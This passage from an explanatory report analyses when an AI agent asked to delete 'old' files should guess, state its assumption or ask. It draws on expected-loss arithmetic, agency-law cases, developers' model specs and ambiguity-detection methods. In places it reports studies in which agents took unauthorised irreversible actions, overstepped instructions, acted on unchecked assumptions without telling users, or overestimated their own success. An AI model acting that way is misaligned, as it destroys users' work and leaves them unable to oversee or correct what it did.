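- L is the loss if a wrong guess stands.
- q is the cost of a question, including the interruption.
- s is the cost of stating the choice, mainly the time she spends reading it.
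- r is the chance that she reads the statement and acts on it if the guess was wrong.
- w is the cost of repairing a wrong guess once she has noticed it.

If the system guesses silently, she loses L whenever the guess is wrong, so her expected loss is (1 − p)L. Stating the assumption always adds a loss of s. If the guess is wrong, she either notices and loses w on the repair, or misses it and loses L, so her expected loss is s + (1 − p)(rw + (1 − r)L). Asking a question has a loss of q, if the answer always settles the matter.

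The table compares three cases in minutes of her working time, with q = 8, s = 1 and r = 0.7. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Case | p | L | w | Silence | Stating | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain guess, easy repair | 0.99 | 20 | 5 | **0.2** | 1.1 | 8 |
| Fairly good guess, easy repair | 0.8 | 20 | 5 | 4 | **2.9** | 8 |
| Fairly good guess, no repair possible | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 21 | **8** |

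With L = 20 and w = 5, guessing silently is best when p is above about 0.90, stating the assumption is best when p is between about 0.26 and 0.90, and asking is best only when p is lower than that. p can be that low when a task has dozens of readings and even the most likely one is improbable.

Comparing the first two formulas shows that a statement is worth making when s is smaller than (1 − p) · r · (L − w). A statement therefore helps most when the guess could easily be wrong, she is likely to read the report, and repair is much less of a burden than the loss. In the third case L − w is zero, so telling her afterwards can't reduce the loss, which is a reason to ask beforehand. The AI system should still report a permanent deletion, because the rule counts only the effect on the present task, and she may need to warn a colleague or word her next instruction differently.

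Asking has a lower expected loss than proceeding silently when p is below 1 − q/L. With q = 8, this threshold is 0.60 for a loss of 20, 0.92 for a loss of 100 and 0.992 for a loss of 1,000. An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask too often about small matters and too rarely about serious ones. Dong and colleagues tested this on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal and diagnosing a disease, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. Their method equalled or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, although those alternatives, which included confidence thresholds, were tuned by hand for each task and penalty for asking. The test used two old models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for the stakes with any model.

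### Choosing a number when one error is worse

For a term such as "old", the agent has to choose a numerical cut-off. If the cut-off is too low, the agent deletes files that the manager still wanted. That is usually worse than setting it too high and leaving unwanted files on the drive, so the agent shouldn't simply use the most likely cut-off or the middle one.

Suppose every year by which the cut-off is too low costs 19 times as much as every year by which it is too high. Let F(x) be the probability that the manager's own cut-off is x years or less. Raising the agent's cut-off slightly above x has two effects:

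1. With probability F(x), her cut-off is no higher than x, and the agent keeps a few more unwanted files, at a cost of 1 unit per year.
2. With probability 1 − F(x), her cut-off is higher, and the agent spares a few more files that she wanted, which saves 19 units per year.

The agent should keep raising the cut-off as long as the saving is larger. The two balance when F(x) = 19 × (1 − F(x)), so F(x) = 19/20 = 0.95. The best choice is therefore the 95th percentile, which her own cut-off has only a 5% chance of exceeding. In general, it is the percentile a/(a + b), where a is the loss per year of deleting too early and b is the loss per year of deleting too late. When a and b are equal, this is the 50th percentile, or median.

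For the drive described earlier, the possible cut-offs of one, three, five and ten years had probabilities of 21%, 29%, 32% and 17%. The median is three years and the 95th percentile is ten. If deleting too early is 19 times as bad as deleting too late, the expected loss is about 35 units for a three-year cut-off, 18 for five years and 6 for ten. If the ratio were only 3 to 1, the agent should choose the 75th percentile, which is five years. If a privacy rule instead made deleting too late four times as bad as deleting too early, the best choice would be the 20th percentile, which is one year.

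*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) reviews proofs that the same percentile remains the best choice if the distance between two cut-offs is measured on any scale that never decreases with age, instead of in years. The agent could count the gigabytes or files between the two cut-offs, for example, as long as the ratio stays 19 to 1. But the percentile rule would no longer apply if the penalty grew with the square of the error. With equal penalties in both directions, for instance, the best choice would then be the mean rather than the median.

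A 95th percentile also depends on the least likely cut-offs, which the agent knows least about. If it has never considered that an accountant might keep everything for fifteen years, its 95th percentile will be too low.

Caution can also defeat the purpose of the task. If the manager needs the 200 gigabytes from the earlier example, only the one-year and three-year cut-offs free enough space. The 95th percentile is then three years, and the agent has lost most of its safety margin. This is a good time to ask her, or to make sure she can get the files back.

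### Where the estimates fail

The simplest way to obtain p is to ask the model for a percentage, but agents tend to overestimate it. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks before starting them, and all were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, the best calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the worst, Qwen3.5-9B, by 38. On the harder one, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports substantial overconfidence in long tasks. It was worse at intermediate steps, when a question is more useful, than at the end. Both papers measured confidence in completing a task, which takes more than understanding the request, so the gaps for p may be different.

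Overconfidence does the most damage when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose an agent believes that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.8. With L = w = 100, it expects to lose 5 minutes by guessing silently and 8 by asking, so it deletes the files without asking, and the true expected loss is 20 minutes. With L = 20 and w = 5, the same error makes the agent guess silently instead of stating its assumption, which raises the true expected loss by about a minute, from 2.9 to 4.

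Better estimates aren't enough if agents don't act on them sensibly. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) used how often models passed a decision to a human to infer how accurate they thought they were and how much confidence they required before acting alone. Their estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The confidence threshold for acting ranged from 53% to over 100% and had little to do with their estimates. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident but cautious, while GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy and acted readily. Developers therefore have to correct both the estimate and the threshold.

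The manager may not know the answer. Let a be the chance that the agent's reading is right after it has asked. If any remaining mistake wastes L minutes, asking loses an average of q + (1 − a)L minutes, and it is better than guessing silently only if (a − p)L is greater than q. In the third case of the table, asking has to raise the chance of a correct reading from 80% to more than 88%. If there is a 50% chance that the manager knows and the agent otherwise returns to its guess, a is 90% and asking is still worthwhile, because it loses 18 minutes on average and guessing loses 20. If she makes up a figure that is no better than the guess, asking loses 28. Asking what the space is for should give a higher a than asking what "old" means.

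The harm a question does also depends on when the agent asks it. LookOut waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that users wanted more time with longer messages. If the user didn't reply, the program withdrew the question after a while. When an agent works overnight, a question at six in the evening may take the manager a few minutes to answer, but the same question at seven, after she has left, may waste the whole night. If the backup fails at midnight because the agent was waiting for an answer, the question has done more harm than many wrong guesses would. The agent can also put several questions in one message, so that asking about both the cut-off and the starting date interrupts her only once.

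The formula for silence also assumes that the manager never finds an unreported mistake herself, but she might notice a missing folder the next morning. Suppose she has a 50% chance of noticing, and the repair takes the same 5 minutes. In the second case of the table, the expected time lost through silence then falls from 4 minutes to 0.2 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20) = 2.5 minutes, slightly less than the 2.9 minutes for stating the assumption. However, a mistake found late will often take longer to repair than one found early, especially if someone has emptied the recycle bin in the meantime.

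When a default serves millions of people, even rare errors add up. At p = 0.99 and L = 20, guessing silently loses an average of 0.2 minutes per task, or 200,000 minutes and 10,000 wrong results over a million tasks. Asking every user would take 8 million minutes, so the number of errors alone doesn't justify it. But a developer can survey some users once and use their answers to improve the default for everyone. Surveying 1,000 users at 8 minutes each would take 8,000 minutes, and if their answers raised p to 0.995, the better default would save 100,000 minutes per million tasks.

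The mistakes may also fall on the same people every time. A default that is right 99% of the time on average could be wrong for everyone once in a hundred tasks, or wrong on every task for one user in a hundred, such as an archivist who always counts from the date of creation. The archivist loses 20 minutes on every task. If the agent stated its assumption, he could correct it, and he would have to do so only once if the agent stored the correction.

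### Reversible steps and drafts

The cost of repair, w, is partly under the agent's control. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by how it can undo them:

- Some actions, such as listing the files, change nothing, so there is nothing to undo.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite. The agent can move a file to the recycle bin and move it back.
- Compensable actions have no exact opposite, but a further action can make up for them. If the agent has told the whole office that the files are gone, it can only send a correction.
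- Irreversible actions, such as erasing the only copy of a file, have no remedy, or none at an acceptable price.

A more capable model can't make an action it has already taken easier to undo. Zhai and colleagues conclude that developers should give agents tools that let them undo actions, and should put irreversible steps late in the work. In the file task, the agent would list the files, move them to the recycle bin, report what it had done and empty the bin only after the manager had had time to object. Because files in the bin may still take up space, she has only until the space runs out to object. If the backup starts tonight, the agent may have to ask about permanent deletion this afternoon.

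An action may be reversible in principle but take too much work to reverse. Suppose the agent's tool puts 40,000 files into one folder without recording where they came from. No files are lost, but putting them back could take someone weeks. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) therefore counts an action as reversible only within a budget, which limits the resources used for recovery, and suggests that an agent turn to a human before acting if no acceptable budget guarantees recovery.

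The recycle bin changes the third case in the table. If it lowers w from 100 to 5 but the loss from an unnoticed mistake stays at 100, stating the assumption takes 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100) = 7.7 minutes on average, slightly less than the 8 for a question. This advantage depends on whether she reads the report, and if r falls below about 0.68, asking takes less time again.

A draft lets the manager correct a mistake before it does any harm. The agent can send her a list of files and say that it will delete them at five o'clock unless she objects. Crossing out a line might take her 2 minutes, which brings the expected loss down to about 7.3 minutes. Nearly all of that comes from the 30% chance that she doesn't look at the list in time. If the agent waits for her approval instead, that risk disappears and the draft becomes a question. It may be easier to answer than "How old is old?",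 since she can recognise a file she needs without having a rule in mind.

Horvitz similarly recommends that, under uncertainty, a program do less but do it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

Experiments with simulated users support acting first when corrections are easy to make. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared a setting where the agent's first answer was final with one where the user could correct it. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, their method asked fewer questions when corrections were possible and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The other methods asked more questions in that setting. In this test, a wrong answer did no damage before the user corrected it, which is true of a draft but not of every reversible action.

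An agent can also learn the drawbacks of each option from experience. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied a simulated environment at 1,036 points in various tasks and tried each available kind of step from each one: asking the user, searching for information, acting reversibly or committing to something irreversible. They scored each attempt by its success, minus penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions, and trained a small model to choose the best step. The model modestly improved the agents' results. Still, 4.3% of the attempts that began with a question led to an unauthorised irreversible action.

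Being able to undo an action helps only if the user learns of the assumption behind it in time. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose that an agent may act on an assumption if it has checked that the assumption is true, if the user has settled it, or if the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. They asked agents, for example, to cancel a flight reservation when the search reported two matches but showed only one. In one version of these tasks, 13 agents had a tool for restoring what they had changed. Agents that had previously held back acted more often in this version. Twelve agents acted on the one record they could see, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

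At that rate, the recycle bin is no longer a reason to proceed without asking. If an agent states its assumption only half the time, the expected time lost is about 14 minutes, midway between 7.7 and 20, compared with 8 for a question. A developer who gives an agent an undo tool could have the software automatically send the manager a list of the moved files, so that the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent to mention its choices.

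## Existing rules for agents given unclear instructions

Courts have some two hundred years of practice in deciding what happens when an order is unclear, because merchants relied on other people to act on short letters and telegrams. Economists have studied which terms the law should supply when a contract leaves them out. While courts mostly decide who pays after a misunderstanding, the companies that develop language models now write rules for handling unclear instructions because they want to prevent misunderstandings.

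Lawyers call the person who gives the orders the principal and the person who carries them out the agent. The manager and her AI system resemble these two parties closely enough to be compared with them, although an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense.

### Honest and reasonable misreadings

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, decided in 1872 by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Livingston had written to Ireland's firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar within a price limit. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm bought and shipped about 400 tons, all it could get at the price, but Livingston refused the cargo.

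His letter could mean that he wanted either a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, which would make 400 tons too little, or about 500 tons in total, in as many shipments as it took. The House of Lords decided for the firm. When an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent honestly acts on one of them, the principal can't reject the result because he meant the other.

The courts treated prices the same way. In *Boden v French* (1851), an agent had orders to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. He sold them at 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit. The court accepted this because the order could mean either 15 shillings in cash on the day or a price worth 15 shillings after allowing for interest. But the rule protects an agent only if the order has more than one fair reading. In *Bertram v Godfray* (1830), an agent had undertaken to sell stock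 when the price stood "at 85 or over". He argued that he could wait for a higher price, but the court held that he had to sell at 85.

The same rule can protect outsiders who deal with the agent. In *Majeed v. Weiss et al*, an early twentieth-century case from Ceylon, an agent misread an ambiguous telegram, and the principal still had to honour the resulting contract. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the Sydney agents of a New York paper manufacturer had to submit all contracts "for approval". The manufacturer took this to mean that no contract existed until it agreed. The High Court of Australia held that the clause could also mean that a contract took effect unless the manufacturer objected within a reasonable time, and that a jury could treat its silence as consent.

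An AI agent relies on silence in the same way if it sends the manager a list of the files and deletes them at five o'clock unless she objects. The Australian court's reasoning applies only if she has received the list and had a reasonable time to look at it.

### When the agent should have asked

Under the 1872 rule, an assistant who erased everything older than three years could answer any complaint by pointing to the word "old". Later judges limited this defence. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab & Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff, a judge of the Court of Appeal, accepted that an agent will normally expect to act on instructions as they stand. But he thought that if the ambiguity is plain from the document itself, it may well be right for the agent to ask the principal to clarify it first, "if time permits". Modern communications made this more reasonable to expect than in 1872, when a question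 from Mauritius to England could take weeks.

Lord Leggatt wrote in the UK Supreme Court case *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) that an agent who interprets an instruction honestly and reasonably does not break the contract by acting on that interpretation, provided it is also reasonable to act without asking what was meant.

Goff's test would apply to the word "old" but not to the choice between the recycle bin and permanent deletion, which the manager never mentions. English law has a separate duty for details that an instruction leaves out. Leggatt explains that when a customer tells a bank to transfer money without saying how, the bank must choose the method with reasonable skill and care. By analogy, a careful assistant would choose the recycle bin or, if that would not free the space, ask the manager.

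An instruction can also be precise and still contain an obvious mistake. In *Hilton v Westminster Bank* (1926), a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked about the mismatch. The House of Lords disagreed on these facts, though it did not question that banks owe their customers such care. If the manager asked her AI agent to delete "the 2018 folder, the one with 40 gigabytes of video", and the only folder with 40 gigabytes of video was the one for 2019, the agent would be in the bank's position.

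An agent's duty to clarify does not cover instructions that are clear but unwise. Criminals had deceived Fiona Philipp, the customer in the 2023 case, into telling Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to hold back a payment that she had unequivocally authorised. Barclays had telephoned her before each of the two transfers, and both times she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. A question that only repeats the instruction won't reveal a mistaken belief behind it. Likewise, the manager would answer yes to "Do you really want to delete the old files?", which would leave all 36 readings open.

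### The Restatement

American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under its section 2.01, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024), an agent has authority for an act if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it. An assistant who chooses a reasonable cut-off for "old" files, then finds that a colleague edits one of them every week, can no longer rely on his earlier belief.

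Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook illustrates the range with a person who has agreed to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to approve each turn of the socket wrench, but the job does not authorise the mechanic to open a laboratory for new braking technology. For unclear instructions, the section sets an order of priority:

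1. If the agent knows what meaning the principal attaches to the words, that meaning counts, even if most people would understand them differently.
2. If he doesn't know, he should read them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context, the facts he has notice of and his duty of loyalty.

If a manager has told her assistant that she calls a file "old" once its project has closed, it doesn't matter what other managers usually mean by the word.

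A comment on the section adds that someone who wants a thing done will normally also want the agent to take the steps it requires. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports that a federal court cited this comment in a dispute about roof shingles. The court held that homeowners were bound by contract terms printed on packages their roofers had opened. Nobody had mentioned the terms when ordering the roof, and the homeowners may never have seen them. An AI agent that accepts a clean-up program's licence conditions to free some disk space similarly settles a detail the user left out.

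Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes the agent as an extension of the principal. In *Defining agency and its scope* (2015), she distinguishes agents from people who look after another's affairs as substitutes, doing what they judge best for that person. An agent has to interpret instructions faithfully, as he reasonably understands the principal would wish when the agent acts. An assistant who is convinced that the manager should keep the staff newsletters may tell her so, but he can't exclude them from the deletion for her own good.

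The law has stricter rules for a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as an agent privately profiting from a sale. The principal must agree to a specific act or type of act, and DeMott adds that the agent must first disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. This requirement resembles the test for a material choice, but agency law applies it to conflicts of interest and has no general rule that an agent must report each honest choice between two readings of an instruction.

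### Two kinds of default

In contract law, a default rule supplies a term when the parties have not agreed on one. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), distinguished defaults by their purpose. A majoritarian default is the term most parties would have chosen, so most of them don't have to write it down. A penalty default is a term that at least one party would not want, so that party has a reason to ask for a different one.

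American sales law handles missing terms in two ways. If a contract for goods has no price, the court supplies a reasonable one. If it has no quantity, the court will not enforce it, which amounts to a quantity of zero. Nobody signs a contract to buy nothing, so the rule makes the parties state a quantity, which they can do far more cheaply than a court can work it out.

Ayres and Gertner also used the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) to show how a default can lead one party to reveal information that the other lacks. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, which kept the mill idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because he could not have foreseen them. A miller who knows this rule will tell the carrier in advance that a delay would be expensive, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

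In the file task, moving files to the recycle bin is a majoritarian default if 80% of managers want to be able to recover what they delete. A rule that an AI agent deletes nothing until the manager gives a cut-off would be a penalty default, like the quantity of zero. The manager would have to give a cut-off to get any files deleted, though she might make one up.

The two kinds of default can differ. If 60% of managers wanted permanent deletion, the majoritarian default would be to erase the files. A developer might still choose to move them to the bin, because a manager who wanted the files gone would see that the drive was still full and say so, while a manager who wanted to keep one of them might not discover its loss for a year.

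It is less obvious which party is better informed. The manager knows why she needs the space, but after ten minutes the AI agent knows much more than she does about what is on the drive. A default that makes only her speak up would leave what the agent has learned hidden. For example, if only the agent has seen the access records, she can't mention that the accountant opens a 2016 spreadsheet every month.

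A penalty default also works only if people know it exists. Companies that ship goods have lawyers who know the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale*. A manager who has never heard that her agent reads "delete" as "move to the recycle bin" has no reason to specify anything else, so the default can't influence what she writes until the agent tells her about it.

### Incomplete contracts and AI

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this literature to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compare the reward a designer gives an AI system to a contract. Every contract has gaps because people can't foresee every situation and some conditions are too hard to describe or verify. The two researchers expect rewards to have gaps for the same reasons, however careful the designer is.

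Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. Its designer did not anticipate a vase in its path, so the robot takes the shortest route and knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes has the same gap in his instructions, but he would walk around the vase. He knows that his employer would object to breaking it, and that a court or his colleagues would regard reasonable care as part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to learn and apply the social norms that fill such gaps for people, in addition to better rewards.

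They also draw on a result from the economics of employment. If an employer ties pay strongly to work that is easy to measure, employees neglect the work that isn't. Weaker incentives can then work better overall. By this reasoning, a grader that can measure free space but not the future usefulness of a file should reward extra gigabytes only weakly.

The comparison doesn't settle which community's norms the system should learn. Nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't break vases, but a law firm and a start-up may have opposite habits about keeping old drafts, and each may think its own habit is too obvious to mention.

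### What developers tell their models

Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude the final authority on how it wants the model to behave, and uses the document in training. The company acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The January 2026 text covers Anthropic's general-access models but not every specialised one. Anthropic said in its announcement that it did not intend the constitution to be a rigid legal document.

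Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the purpose behind them and the standards a user would take for granted. A programmer who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The programmer would also expect the answer in the same programming language, but might not think to ask for that. On the shared drive, an agent that followed this advice would report 80 gigabytes of duplicate videos from last month to the manager but would not delete them, because they are not old.

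Anthropic says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should not build elaborate theories about what the user "really" wants. On long autonomous tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for a way to ask someone while continuing other work, or make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then.

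OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is broadly similar. OpenAI wants its models to follow the letter and spirit of an instruction, and to serve the user's implied intentions without overstepping. In a live conversation, a model should consider asking a question if the request is significantly ambiguous. If a wrong guess would do little harm, it should answer using a reasonable assumption, and either state the assumption or add a question. As in the previous section, the model has to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the burden of asking.

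For agents, OpenAI adds the idea of a scope of autonomy. Before a long task, the user and the model should agree, explicitly or implicitly, on which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, how much time and money it may use and when it must stop for approval. A good scope keeps interruptions rare and avoids unwelcome surprises. For the file task, the scope might be "Move anything you like to the recycle bin. Check with me before you empty it."

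### Prompting guides

Both companies also publish guides for businesses that write standing instructions for a model, and some of the sample instructions are much blunter than the behaviour documents. One sample in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025), for agents that should finish a job without supervision, tells the model never to hand the task back because of uncertainty and not to ask a person to confirm assumptions, since it can always adjust later. The model should act on the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user afterwards.

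Adjusting later is easy for a programmer whose tools keep every earlier version of the code, but impossible after a permanent deletion. Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI makes this distinction by advising developers to have the agent consult the user at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file than before searching text, and at a lower level before making a payment than before browsing a shop.

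OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 prompting guide* (2025) includes a sample instruction for ambiguous questions, under which the model should point out the ambiguity and then either ask one to three precise questions or present two or three plausible interpretations with labelled assumptions. Anthropic's guide to prompting its Claude 4 models has two opposite sample instructions. Under one, Claude infers the most useful action when the user's intention is unclear and carries it out, using its tools to look up missing details. Under the other, it only researches and recommends until the user clearly asks for a change. Newer models have since replaced the ones these guides were written for, but a business can still give a new model the same instructions.

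The table below applies each rule to the manager's request, first when she is at her desk and then when she has gone home and the backup starts at midnight.

| Rule | She can answer within minutes | She is away until morning |
|---|---|---|
| English case law | The agent should have "old" clarified, because the ambiguity is obvious. | The agent may act on a reasonable reading, with care in how it deletes. |
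| Anthropic's constitution | Claude asks, because the request is genuinely ambiguous and the action may be destructive. | Claude leaves a question, does the reversible work and pauses before it erases anything. |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model asks, because a wrong guess could do serious harm. | The model stays within the agreed scope and prefers steps that it can undo. |
| GPT-5 sample for unsupervised agents | The model picks a cut-off, deletes the files and reports the cut-off. | The model does the same. |
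| GPT-5.2 sample for ambiguous questions | The model asks up to three questions or sets out two or three readings. | The model sets out the readings, and the files stay where they are. |

Under all of these rules, an agent should look for the most plausible meaning of an instruction. Under case law and both behaviour documents, its duty to ask for clarification also depends on whether someone can answer in time. The sharpest conflict is between OpenAI's Model Spec, which allows questions, and the company's sample instruction, which forbids them.

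Both developers let businesses change much of a model's ordinary behaviour, so the behaviour documents' rules on unclear instructions are defaults that apply unless a business replaces them. A business that copies the sample for unsupervised agents has replaced the default, and the manager who uses its product may never know. Later sections cover how far models follow these rules in practice.

### What does not carry over from law

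*Ireland v Livingston* decided who had to bear a loss. Livingston could have written a clearer letter, so it was fair that he paid for the sugar. The Restatement, by contrast, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, which can be neither a principal nor an agent. A program has no money to pay damages, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make it more careful. If an AI agent told to delete "old" files erases the wrong ones, any claim has to be against a company or a person, and it may depend more on the terms of service than on what "old" could reasonably mean.

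The 1872 rule would therefore be a poor training target. It excuses every honest and reasonable reading equally, so a grader based on it would give one-year and ten-year cut-offs the same mark. That is fair to a human agent who has done his best, but the manager would still lose files she wanted. A developer can ask for more, such as the most likely reading or the one that would do the least damage if wrong.

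The standard of "a reasonable person in the agent's position" is also harder to apply to an AI. Anthropic says Claude differs from a human professional in that it often can't verify whom it is talking to, see the wider situation or remember earlier conversations, and may have no colleague to consult. But an AI agent can look some things up much faster than a human assistant, such as by checking in a few minutes when each of 40,000 files was last opened. If a court expected an agent to consider everything it could easily have looked up, an AI agent would have fewer excuses than a person.

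Anthropic also points out that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their mistakes are correlated. A merchant who misreads a letter affects one cargo, but a model that takes "old" to mean the creation date may do so on the same day in every office that uses it.

The old cases relied heavily on shared customs of trade. A stockbroker told to sell shares could not sell them on credit, even if the client hadn't forbidden it, because brokers did not usually do so. A horse dealer's agent could promise a buyer that a horse was sound. A private owner's servant could make that promise at a public fair, but not in a private sale. An experienced groom would have known these customs. A language model may have read about them, but it often doesn't know which customs the person instructing it follows.

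English judges were also unwilling to apply a custom to someone who had never heard of it. By custom at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, an insurer could pay a claim by cancelling a debt that the customer's broker owed the insurer. In *Sweeting v Pearce* (1859), the court held that this custom did not bind a customer who was unaware of it, so he could still demand his money. Computer administrators have customs too, and many assume that deleted files remain in a backup for thirty days. An AI agent that relies on this when it empties the manager's recycle bin should first check that her company keeps such a backup, and tell her how long she has to ask for a file back.

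## Detecting that a task is underspecified

An agent can follow the rules for unclear instructions only if it notices that an instruction is unclear. If it never considers that a file's age could be measured from when the file was last opened, it won't know to ask the manager which meaning they intended or to disclose the one it chose.

Wen and colleagues assessed whether research agents noticed gaps in their tasks by sorting the agents' replies into those that asked a question, those that stated an assumption and those that showed no sign of recognising a gap. The last group may include agents that saw the gap but didn't mention it. A better way of finding gaps would help agents that missed them, but agents that stayed silent need to start reporting what they notice.

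### Vague requests in ordinary use

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from Claude's website between 25 April and 9 May 2026. A language model labelled 49.7% of them as containing friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, or about 21% of all conversations, the cause was a vague request combined with a misreading by Claude. A vague request alone caused another 18.8% of the friction, and Claude alone caused 38.6%, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts.

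Some of this friction was useful, because the count includes exchanges that ended in a clearer request. But the count would miss any wrong guess that the user never noticed. The labels are also approximate. The Stanford team adjusted its labelling instructions until the model's labels matched people's on ten test conversations per category, but privacy rules prevented it from checking the labels against the Claude conversations.

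*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five agent set-ups on underspecified server maintenance tasks. It reports that cues about how far the damage could spread had only a weak effect on whether the agents overstepped their instructions. The sample did not include agents such as Claude Code.

### Hard tasks and open requests

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent can be unsure for different reasons. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts, or because the user never gave a colour or size. Searching more carefully helps when there are many similar shirts, but only the user can supply a missing colour or size. A single confidence score doesn't show which problem the agent has, so it isn't enough for deciding when to ask.

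High confidence can be misleading too. An agent may be 95% sure that its command will delete exactly the files that nobody has opened for three years, and it may be right. But if the manager meant files created more than three years ago, the agent will still delete the wrong files.

### Sampling and comparing results

The main method of detection looks at what a model does with a request instead of how confident it says it is:

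1. The model attempts the same request several times, with some randomness, so that it can produce different readings.
2. The software runs the attempts on the same inputs and groups those that give the same result.
3. It measures how widely the attempts spread across the groups.

A common measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the share of attempts in each group. Entropy is 0 when all attempts agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two groups.

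Suppose the agent on the shared drive writes ten deletion commands and, before running any of them, lists the files each would remove. Five commands delete files last opened more than three years ago, three delete files last opened more than five years ago, and two delete files created more than three years ago. If the three rules select different files, the entropy of the lists is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits.

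Now suppose the drive has no files last opened between three and five years ago. The first two rules produce the same list, so the ten commands form one group of eight and one of two. The entropy falls to 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. The choice between three and five years no longer adds to the entropy because it makes no difference on this drive. The remaining disagreement is about the starting date, which determines whether the agent deletes the 2017 budget template that is still in weekly use.

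For answers in ordinary language, which a computer can't run, a related measure called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning.

Sampling finds only the readings that the model happens to produce. If all ten commands move files to the recycle bin, sampling won't reveal that the manager never said whether the deletion should be permanent. Entropy also doesn't measure how large a difference is. Two lists that differ by one lunch menu count as different, just like two that differ by 10,000 contracts, so the agent still has to judge whether a choice matters. Making ten attempts at every step of a long task also takes about ten times as much computation as making one.

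### Separating errors from open readings

Attempts can also disagree because some of them contain mistakes. Input clarification ensembling, one of the methods that Matsnev reviews, deals with this by writing several clarified versions of the request and sampling answers to each. The total entropy then has two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each version + entropy due to the choice of version

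Once a version settles a point, that point can't cause disagreement within that version. In the table, the agent writes the same number of commands for "three years since last opening" as for "three years since creation", and every command selects either list A or list B.

| Situation | Commands for "last opening" | Commands for "creation" | Total | Within versions | Due to the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
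| The starting date matters and the commands are correct | All select A | All select B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The starting date doesn't matter, but half the commands misread the dates | Half select A, half B | Half select A, half B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The starting date matters and a few commands are wrong | 90% select A | 90% select B | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The total is 1 bit in every row, but asking about the starting date would help only in the first and third. In the second, the agent needs to correct its code.

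### Testing one question at a time

ClarifyGPT, an earlier method for programming tasks, samples programs from a request and bases its questions on their disagreements. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, object that these disagreements may come from coding errors even when the request is clear. Their method starts from possible questions instead:

1. The model lists questions in several rounds, usually until two rounds in a row add nothing new, and writes two plausible answers to each.
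2. It drops questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour or that the request already answers. To drop a question as answered, it has to cite the passage that answers it.
3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, two or more programs on each side agree with each other and the two sides give different results.

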